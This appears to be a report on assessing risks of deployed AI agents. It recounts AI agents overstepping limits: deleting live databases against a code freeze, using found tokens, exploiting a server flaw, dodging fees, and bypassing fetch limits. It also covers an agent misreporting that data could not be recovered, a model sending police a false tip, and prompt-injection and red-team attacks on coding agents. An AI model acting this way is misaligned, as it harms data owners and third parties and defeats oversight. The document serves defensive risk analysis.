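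Restricting replies is not enough on its own, because anyone can become a customer by buying a mug. With the second change as well, the only customer data the agent can reach belongs to the person who will receive the reply. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the general reason for this limit, which is that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions are authorised, so a company also has to check on whose behalf the agent is acting. The shop's database password gives access to every order, although the agent deals with one customer at a time.

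Outgoing messages should also be plain text, with no images or links. This prevents leaks like those in the two Microsoft products, including when staff open a message the agent has passed on. It also makes it harder to defraud customers using the shop's email address.

After the first two changes, the answers to Willison's questions are still yes if the questions are taken literally, because the agent reads strangers' text, sees private data and sends email. It passes only if the third question is taken to mean whether private data can reach someone who isn't entitled to it. Meta allows something close to this reading, because it counts sending only to trusted recipients as removing the third property. Here, the customer is trusted only with the details of one order.

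Under the redesign, customers who write from a different address than the one on their order will have to wait for a member of staff. McKerchar reports that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful, so the shop should count how many of its 2,000 monthly emails come from these customers. The agent can still answer questions from people who haven't bought anything, using a session with no order data.

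Refunds remain a problem under Meta's rule. Sending the money back to the original payment method limits what an attacker can gain, but the agent still changes a sensitive system in response to a stranger's text. Staff could approve every refund, or the shop could separate the model that reads the email from the part that issues refunds.

*L3M* (2026), which presents software for running agents, describes such a separation, called a "quarantined reader". A second model with no access to files or the network reads the untrusted text and answers one question with yes, no or unclear. The main agent receives only that word. Instructions planted in the text may take over the reader, but they can only change that word.

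In the shop, the reader could output yes or no to whether an email reports a damaged item, and ordinary software could then apply fixed refund rules. An attacker could still get a false yes, but so could a customer who lies about a broken mug, a risk the shop already faced before it had an agent. This design would not suit the whole job, because answering open questions requires more information from the email than a yes or no.

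### Human approval and stronger models

Meta's fallback for an agent with all three properties is human approval, and evidence from 2026 suggests that people are poor at it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test with 1,053 paid software developers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the developers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which software decides what to block, stopped 89% of the same commands.

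Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and approving a coding agent's commands differs from approving refunds. The decline over a session is still a warning for the shop. If staff had to approve every reply, they would get about 95 requests per working day. McKerchar recommends keeping human approval for rare and irreversible actions and automating the safe and frequent ones. The shop would then send staff the refunds that the fixed rules don't settle, and let ordinary replies go out without approval.

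Models have also become harder to trick. Willison reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside company to attack its coding agent in July 2026, and that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. In August, however, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time (Willison, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026).

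Meta's rule applies only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The two results from the summer of 2026 suggest that models are closer to this than they were in 2025, but that a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't prove they have reached it. The shop can't know when an update will weaken its supplier's model. Limiting the agent to one order takes little effort and works equally well however easy the model is to trick.

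### Harm without an attacker

Both screens address attacks, but much of what can go wrong with an agent doesn't involve an attacker. Willison treats accidental damage, such as deleting the wrong files, as a separate problem from prompt injection. Meta says its rule doesn't sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes, invented answers or excessive privileges. An agent that takes instructions only from trusted staff passes both screens but could still delete the customer database by accident.

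Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds harms that arise when an agent seems to be working normally. People may rely on a wrong answer because nothing about it looks wrong. If the shop agent told a customer that the returns period was 30 days when it was 14, the customer might plan on having 30. That mistake would involve neither a stranger's instructions nor private data.

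Microsoft also points out that models perform differently across languages and dialects. The shop agent might therefore turn down more valid complaints in one of its two languages. Each refusal could look reasonable on its own, so staff would notice the pattern only by comparing refund rates between the languages.

The redesign does not prevent such errors. If the agent misread the returns policy and refunded every late parcel, each payment would still go to the right customer, for the right order, by the original payment method.

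## The Replit agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. No attacker was involved. The agent belonged to Replit, a website where people build software by describing what they want in plain language, a practice called vibe coding. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. Lemkin posted about the project on X as he worked, and his posts and screenshots are the main evidence of what happened.

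### What happened

Lemkin had the agent build a front end, the part of an app that users see, for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He was delighted at first, and in a 17 July post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. By then he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25-a-month plan.

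The next day, Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding bugs by inventing data and reports. He had also declared a code freeze, a ban on changes to the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent still ran commands that deleted the database. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a mistake whether or not the explanation is true.

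The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. Replit had a rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, but the agent said that it didn't work for databases and that every version was gone. On 19 July, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. In his later account on the SaaStr website, Lemkin says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its false answer may have been a guess, although he called it a lie.

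Some of the reported details are doubtful. The database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Tom's Hardware attributes these figures to the agent's own admission, and Lemkin repeats them. The agent also said it had destroyed months of work, but Lemkin had been building the app for little more than a week. SFist (2025) relays his claim that the agent fabricated user data to cover up the deletion. In The Register's chronology, however, his complaints about fake data came before the deletion, and a database of 4,000 fictional people was a separate error. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* says Lemkin could not roll back the changes. The agent had told him this, but it turned out to be false. He recovered the data, so the direct loss seems to have been about a day of disruption.

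### Three separate causes

The agent's credentials gave it access to production data, which the live app uses. Replit apps at the time had one database for both development and live use, so a command the agent ran while building the app affected the real contacts. Lemkin writes that his team never thought development and live use would share a database.

The code freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Such text makes some of the model's outputs less likely but does not change the agent's permissions, and its login permitted deletion. Lemkin says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters, but repeating an instruction does not change permissions either. On 20 July, after the recovery, he wrote that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent had broken another one seconds after he posted this.

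Finally, nobody seems to have tested whether the database could be recovered. If Lemkin had rolled it back once before, he would have known that the agent was wrong about rollback. A login without access to live data would have prevented the deletion, as would software that blocked all changes during the freeze, but a recovery test would not have.

### What an hour of analysis could have found

Suppose Lemkin had stopped for an hour before connecting the agent to real contacts, and had asked three questions.

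| Question | What he would have found | Cause exposed |
|---|---|---|
| What is the worst single action the agent can take? | It can delete the live database. | The credentials reached production data. |
| What enforces the limit? | Only a sentence in the chat does. | The restriction existed only as text. |
| Can we restore the data? | A rollback brings it back, whatever the agent says. | Nobody had tested the recovery path. |

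Lemkin would have had to answer the first and third questions by experiment. He believed the agent could only damage a test copy, so he might have given that as his answer about the worst action. He could have checked by adding an invented contact during development and looking for it in the live app. Then he could have deleted the contact, rolled the app back and seen whether the contact returned. Each test would probably have taken a few minutes.

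The question about enforcement is easy to answer, but acting on the answer was harder because Replit offered no setting that would enforce a freeze. Lemkin could still have built the app with invented contacts, or kept a copy of the real ones somewhere the agent could not reach. He puts the time spent on vibe coding before the deletion at more than 100 hours, so an hour of analysis would have added less than 1%.

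The three questions look obvious because we know what went wrong. At the time, a sensible person with an hour to spare might have asked whether strangers could log in to the app, whether the contacts could leak, or how high the bill might climb, and missed the risk of deletion. But like the screen for data theft, the three questions don't require anyone to predict how the agent will fail, because the worst single action is the same whether it misreads a query, ignores an instruction or obeys a planted one. That is a reason to ask them early, but it doesn't prove they would have caught more than other questions.

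Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known how often AI makes false statements, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion. Challenging those claims would have shortened the crisis.

### Which of Replit's changes set a hard limit

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised Lemkin a refund and announced several changes within days. The changes differ in how much they leave to the user's judgment.

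Separating the development and production databases put a hard limit on what Replit's agent can do to live data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the first version, a beta release in which developers could test changes without endangering live data. Replit's current documentation states that the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure, such as a new column, reach the live version only when the user publishes the app and approves them. The user no longer has to guess what the agent might do to the production data during development.

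The restriction has gaps. Publishing can still destroy data if the user approves carelessly. For example, if someone renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the column's data. An app can also use a database from another provider, which the restriction may not cover. Users can also undo the separation between the development and live databases themselves. On Replit's forum, in *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls the separation "a little annoying", and someone suggests in a reply pointing the live app at the development database, which would recreate Lemkin's set-up.

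The planning-only mode has changed more over time. Replit (2025) released it as Plan mode on 5 September 2025. According to Replit's *Plan Mode*, users selected it from a menu to discuss a project without changing code or data, and the agent began work only after they clicked "Start building". Lemkin welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Replit's more recent documentation describes planning "without a separate mode" and advises users to say explicitly if they want a plan without implementation. The restriction therefore seems to depend on the prompt again, though the separate databases still protect the live data if the agent ignores the prompt.

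Replit also improved its backups and gave the agent access to the company's documentation, according to Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, a summary of Replit's own post. That access makes a false answer about recovery less likely but doesn't rule it out, so users still need to try a rollback themselves. They also need to know that a rollback discards every change made after the saved state, so a business that took 40 orders in the meantime could lose them.

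### The same causes at PocketOS

The best-documented database deletion by an agent in 2026 happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, sent one request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, and deleted the production database and the backups stored with it. This happened on 24 April, since Crane's post of the 25th says "yesterday". Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as Friday 25 April, but the 25th was a Saturday.

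The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that two credentials did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) instead of asking for help. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that the agent used an access token it had found, and that the team had not realised how much the token allowed. The Verge cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot.

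All three causes recurred. The token reached production data from a test environment. The restriction was written text, since Crane, who posts on X as lifeof_jer, writes that the agent afterwards listed the specific safety rules it had violated. PocketOS's recovery path also failed. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that the backups were on the same volume as the live data and Railway's interface deleted both without asking for confirmation.

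PocketOS fared worse than SaaStr. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, puts the loss at three months of customer data, and staff had to start rebuilding records by hand. According to The Verge, the company eventually recovered the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Crane's subtitle refers to a "30-hour timeline", so the figure may cover the whole crisis and not just the outage.

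PocketOS also shows how a team could ask the three questions and still get the wrong answers. It had separate environments and backups, so the worst action seemed limited and the data seemed recoverable. To find the problem, someone would have had to check what the token permitted and whether the backups would survive deletion of the whole volume. A test that restored one deleted record might well have succeeded and falsely reassured the team.

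Crane blamed the suppliers, while many people online blamed him. Only Railway could have added a confirmation step to its interface, but PocketOS could have kept a backup elsewhere.

Later reports suggest that such accidents continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Anthropic's coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased a finished season of a Swedish television show.

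The shop can run an equivalent check by logging in with the agent's own database password and trying to alter or delete an invented order. The agent only needs to look up orders, so the database should reject the attempt. If it doesn't, the shop should replace the password with one for a read-only account. Refunds and sent emails can't be rolled back, so for those the shop has to rely on limits that apply before the agent acts.

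### What a list of incidents can't show

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The collection shows that such accidents happen, but it can't show how often, because it leaves out the agents that ran without trouble. The 188 cases would be about 1.9% of 10,000 deployments, but only about 0.002% of 10 million. The collection may also be missing deletions that companies kept quiet about.

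Incidents alone cannot show how often short analyses fail. Lemkin and Crane evidently missed something important, but there is no public record of how long either spent considering the risks beforehand. Other teams may have spent an hour on the same questions, restricted a password and had no accident to report. Some will have done no analysis and been lucky. To compare short analyses with long ones, researchers would have to follow a group of deployments from the start, record how much analysis each team did, and count the failures.

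## Air Canada's chatbot and Anthropic's test agents

The agents at Replit and PocketOS could delete a database because their credentials gave them access to one, but an agent without such credentials may still need more than a little analysis. Air Canada lost a legal claim over a chatbot that, as far as anyone knows, could only answer questions. A model that Anthropic was testing sent false information to the police through a public form that needed no login.

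### What the chatbot told a passenger

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares (reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family). According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But the answer linked to a page on the same website that said the airline did not accept requests after the trip.

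Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for $794.98 and $845.38 (amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars) and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Months of emails followed. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay.

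The airline told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Its only known ability was to send text to customers, and nothing in the decision suggests that it could book a seat or pay a refund.

### The airline's defence and the tribunal's answer

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

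The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone false or misleading information through a lack of reasonable care. It has five elements.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. | It did, as a company selling a service to a consumer. |
| The information was untrue or misleading. | The chatbot's answer was inconsistent with the airline's own web page. |
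| Air Canada gave it negligently. | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it. | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. |
| Relying on it caused a loss. | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. |

The link to the correct page did not help Air Canada because Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Some laws require a notice that the customer is talking to software, but such a notice would probably not have helped either, since both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them, so the decision leaves open whether clear terms would have protected it.

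The decision is less helpful to a team that wants to know how much checking is enough. Rivers mentioned no testing by the airline and did not say what reasonable care would have involved. A dated list of test questions and corrected answers would at least have given the airline some evidence of care.

The decision also has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases.

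Air Canada had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The tribunal made two $10 errors when adding up the fares, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, so by its own figures the damages should have been $670.88.

### Whether a light check was proportionate

If the mistake had affected only one passenger, a light check would have been reasonable. Suppose an employee needed a day to compare the chatbot's answers to common questions with the airline's policies, at a cost of $320. Ignoring the time employees spent on the dispute, the check would pay for itself only if it had at least a 39% chance of preventing an $812 claim. An airline that expected only one such mistake could sensibly have skipped the check.

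But a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Suppose 5,000 people asked about bereavement fares in a year, and one in ten bought a ticket because of the answer. If each lost as much as Moffatt, those 500 people would lose about $325,000. If 25 of them claimed and won, the airline would pay about $20,000, more than 60 times the cost of the check, and the other 475 would bear about $309,000 themselves. These figures are invented, and the decision does not record how many customers received the wrong answer, but they show why the cost of one error is a poor guide to how much checking is worthwhile. A company that counts only its own losses will also stop checking too early, because most of the people it misleads will never claim.

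A mistake is easier to find when a system repeats it. If the chatbot gave everyone the same answer, a single test question about applying after a trip would have exposed the error. A single question is less likely to expose an error in the shop agent, because its language model composes each reply afresh. It might state the returns policy correctly nine times out of ten, so one correct answer is little evidence that it is reliable.

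The shop's 50-euro limit doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because it applies to payments, not promises. The agent could tell a customer that the shop will take back a 400-euro order after 60 days. The payment service would reject the refund, but the customer would have the promise in writing, and local law would determine whether the shop had to keep it. The shop could reduce the risk by having ordinary software insert the returns policy, word for word, into every reply about returns. The model could still contradict the policy elsewhere in the message, but the customer would see the correct rule without having to follow a link.

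### What Anthropic's agents did on real websites

Moffatt was a customer, so a team listing the people its chatbot might mislead would have thought of someone like him. The people affected in the second case had no connection with the system. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

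*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes in detail cases that arose during web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. The agents were not assigned to break into anything, and their tasks explain why they had live web access. For example, one model needed a scientific tool hosted by a university, and another was gathering data for a researcher's statistics project.

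Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives details of both. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach the university's tool, it found a script on the server that returned any requested file. The model used the script to obtain the script's own code, then exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. In the statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 avoided a state agency's data fee by copying a token from the agency's online dashboard and querying the database behind it. In another case, the same model found working tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map.

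A list of the credentials the team had issued would have missed these tokens. Similarly, PocketOS's team had not expected its agent to find and use a token that gave access to live data. An agent that can read web pages or files can also read any passwords and keys carelessly left in them, so it may gain privileges beyond those it had on the first day.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

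The form that caused the most trouble did not even require the agent to find a token. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, one of those pages was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe the perpetrator. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m.

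According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The first four rules cover much of what a team would think of when listing privileges. Submitting a tip form broke none of those four, because it requires no account or payment and the model entered nobody's personal details. Only the rule against destructive submissions could have applied, and a model could easily take "destructive" to mean deleting something. Anthropic acknowledged that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

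Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This explains the university server and the state database, but it fits the police tip poorly because no restriction blocked the model. Anthropic says that in that case the model seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the model did roughly what its instructions asked, and the mistake was letting it practise on live pages.

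According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks that stating the target, permitted actions and network boundary more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic also expects vague tasks to come up daily in ordinary use, so it does not rely on better instructions alone.

### Minimal impact and an unacceptable delay

Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found "had minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted the Trump administration to warn AI companies to secure their systems.

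Police records support Anthropic's assessment of the murder tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. The police still objected that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators", and told technology companies to prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

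Anthropic and the police can both be right, because Anthropic was describing the outcome and the police were also concerned with what could have happened. The tip did no harm partly because it landed in spam, which was luck and not the result of an Anthropic safeguard. A detective might have dismissed it anyway, since it was vague and had no contact details, but a tip that named a neighbour could have led to a police visit. A team that records the Philadelphia case as harmless overlooks the part luck played.

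Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Because the institute had deliberately left internet access on and disabled the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its general releases, this rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer service agent would do such things. The exercise does show that an agent working on a simulated task can affect real people and organisations if it has access to the internet.

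Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built software that, in testing, blocked every case in the report. That is a weak test because the developers already knew those cases. Cutting off internet access is more reliable because it also works on behaviours nobody has anticipated, but it rules out tests that need the live web. A small team can do the same with little effort by testing its agent on saved copies of web pages and sending its test emails to its own addresses.

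### Counting the time until somebody notices

Likelihood and impact are not enough to estimate the harm from a mistake that an agent repeats, because the total also depends on how long the mistake continues:

total harm = mistakes per day × harm per mistake × days until somebody stops it

Suppose the shop agent gives five customers a day the wrong returns period, and each wrong answer costs the shop or the customer 18 euros, the price of a mug. The loss is 90 euros a day. If the error lasts 72 days, which is how long the murder tip went unnoticed, the total is 6,480 euros, but if an employee checks the replies once a week, it is at most 630 euros. The agent's privileges and the quality of its model are the same in both cases.

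In practice, detection can take months.

| Mistake | When it came to light | Time taken | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot gives the wrong answer, 11 November 2022 | 8 February 2023, when the airline conceded the error | 89 days | The customer sent a screenshot. |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip, 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days | Anthropic found it in its own test logs. |
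| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains unauthorised access to an outside system, January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months | Anthropic was collecting records to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. |

Reporting the tip added to the delay. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about it on 7 October, nine days after finding it. Anthropic's own report gives the date as 8 October and says the company acted as soon as its technical review was complete. The police thus learned of the tip 81 or 82 days after the model submitted it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) adds that the email notifying the police of the tip went to spam, so neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until Anthropic looked through its logs.

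Anthropic could discover the incidents because it kept logs, but it still had to search them for the right thing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including the one from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

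The shop has a much easier job, with about 24,000 emails a year. An employee could probably find every wrong statement about the returns period in a few minutes by searching the week's sent mail for "days". This works only for mistakes somebody has thought to look for, so it is also worth reading a few replies at random.

Faster detection is less useful when one action does all the damage. If a false tip had sent detectives to somebody's door, finding the tip in the log the next day would have been too late to prevent the visit.

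### People who cannot complain

Air Canada discovered its error because Moffatt, who had lost money, had a screenshot and kept writing to the airline. Moffatt first applied for the refund six days after the chatbot's answer, so an employee who asked where the claim came from might have found the mistake in November. The Philadelphia police had no such opportunity because they did not know the tip was there, and with the name and contact fields empty, nothing in it pointed to Anthropic.

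People who receive a bad reply from the shop can see who sent it, but if they answer, their complaint goes to the mailbox that the agent reads. The agent may then defend its mistake or apologise without telling anyone. The mail software should therefore forward to staff any message that disputes an earlier reply. A rule such as forwarding every thread in which the customer has written three times would catch many of these messages without relying on the model to detect its own errors.

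The shop agent can't fill in web forms, so it could not repeat the Philadelphia incident. That would change if the staff gave it a web browser to track parcels. The browser needs no password, so a list of the agent's credentials would not show the change. Yet the agent could now submit a lost-parcel claim to the courier in a customer's name, post a review of a competitor or write to the police. The shop needs only the courier's tracking page, so the software should load no other page and refuse to submit forms. It should also check the final address of every link, because a shortened link can redirect to a different address.

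## Sorting a helpdesk agent's actions into risk tiers

One agent can take actions that differ greatly in risk. The shop agent looks up orders and pays refunds, and staff who checked every lookup as carefully as a refund would waste most of their time. A team can assign each kind of action a risk tier. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells agents for office administration, did this for the agent that runs its own IT helpdesk. IMDA included the case in version 1.5 of its framework, published on 20 May 2026.

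### How Dayos sorted its tickets

IMDA lists nine factors that affect an agent's risk. Besides those already described, they include how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent sees sensitive data, how complex the task and the system are, and whether an outside company supplies the agent. IMDA gives no weights or formula, so each organisation has to decide how to combine them.

Dayos assigned each type of helpdesk request, or ticket, to a tier based on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

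| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | It proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user is satisfied. A reviewer audits a sample biweekly. |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, diagnosis of failed connections between systems | It finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. |
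| 3 | 10% | Software releases to live systems, security changes, permission changes | Nothing. People handle these tickets. |

Another team would not be able to reproduce this sorting exactly, because IMDA's account omits the individual scores and how Dayos combined them. The question about human review is especially hard to apply, because if nobody can realistically review an action, that could be a reason to automate it if it is harmless or to forbid it if it is dangerous.

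The agent reads each ticket and judges its urgency and complexity, so an error or a planted instruction could send a dangerous request down the automatic route. Dayos' *Singapore IMDA Defines What Qualifies as Agentic AI* (2026), a press release, states that access controls on the agent's tools block unauthorised actions whatever the model decides. Those controls should stop a mislabelled ticket from triggering a software release. They offer less protection against a fraudulent password reset, because the agent is allowed to reset passwords.

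The case study contains little outcome data. Dayos retired its previous helpdesk software, ServiceNow, in 45 days and cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year. That figure does not account for the cost of building, running and supervising the replacement, which Dayos sells to other companies for at least $60,000 a year. IMDA's account does not include the number of tickets, wrong resolutions, reversed actions or security incidents, or what the audits found.

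The 60% is the share of tickets in Tier 1, not the share the agent resolved correctly. According to a press release for another Dayos product, the agent resolves "60% of Tier 1 tickets" autonomously. If Tier 1 means the same thing in both places, the agent resolves only 36% of all tickets without help. But "Tier 1" in the release may have its helpdesk industry meaning, first-line support, in which case the two figures can't be compared.

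Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to respond. Few rejections and fast responses may mean people approve whatever they see. Reporting both figures for Tier 2 would have helped readers judge whether the engineers' approval was a real check.

### Whether a password reset can be undone

Dayos automates Tier 1 on the grounds that every action in it is reversible, so errors can do no lasting damage, but a password reset can if an impostor requests it. A second reset undoes a mistaken one if the right person asked for it, but it can't undo what an impostor may already have done, such as reading email, copying files or getting into other accounts.

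Asking the user to confirm doesn't stop an impostor either, because the person who confirms is whoever opened the ticket. Dayos may check users' identities in some other way, but IMDA doesn't mention it in its account.

Clorox, the American cleaning-products maker, claims that resets of this kind cost it $380 million. It is suing Cognizant, the contractor that staffed its helpdesk, according to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*. Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 a caller posing as an employee got the helpdesk to reset the employee's passwords without checking the caller's identity. In further calls that day, the helpdesk reset the employee's multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) and changed the phone number that received the codes. The attacker then used the same method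 to take over an IT security employee's account, which had wider access.

Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing, so a biweekly audit would have been far too slow to help. Cognizant denies responsibility and blames Clorox's own defences, saying Clorox hired it for a narrow range of helpdesk services, not for cybersecurity. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reports that a California judge dismissed one claim in March 2026 but let most of the suit proceed. The allegations are unproven, but nobody disputes that the attack disrupted Clorox for months.

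In 2026, an AI agent made a mistake similar to that of Clorox's human helpdesk staff. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta had introduced an AI support assistant in March that could "resolve account issues from start to finish". Krebs on Security (2026) describes how attackers got it to add an email address to somebody else's account during a password reset. The assistant apparently treated location as evidence of identity. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that attackers used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the account's owner.

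All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password* reports that 20,225 accounts were affected between 17 April and 31 May, about 450 a day. Attackers posted pro-Iranian images from the Obama White House's dormant account. Meta could return such an account to its owner, but it couldn't undo what people had already seen. Meta announced a fix on 1 June, though The Next Web reports that more users said they had lost access the next day.

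Both cases contradict the idea that a password reset is fully reversible, and the Clorox case suggests that a single reset can lead to very serious harm. Neither case shows that Dayos's agent has the same weakness, and an internal helpdesk serves far fewer people than Instagram, so one flaw would expose fewer accounts.

Dayos could keep most of the time savings by splitting password resets into smaller categories. The agent could still send a reset link to an address or device already on file. A person would handle any request to change that address or device, any reset for an administrator, and any second reset of the same account within a day. The caller in the Clorox case would have triggered at least two of these rules.

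Access requests need a similar division. Dayos lets the agent handle them but reserves permission changes for people, even though granting access normally changes somebody's permissions. Perhaps the agent handles only routine requests that a manager has approved in advance, but IMDA doesn't specify which requests the agent can handle, so a team that copies the table would have to decide.

### Why an average can hide a severe risk

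Many schemes give the whole agent one tier, which takes less work but requires a rule for combining scores. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, dated July 2026, scores twelve dimensions of an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high). An agent is high risk if it scores a 3 on any dimension or has the highest level of autonomy. An agent with at least one 2 and no 3s is medium risk, and an agent with only 1s is normally low risk.

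The scheme's developers chose this maximum rule because an average can conceal one serious problem. Suppose an agent scores 1 on eleven dimensions and 3 on the other:

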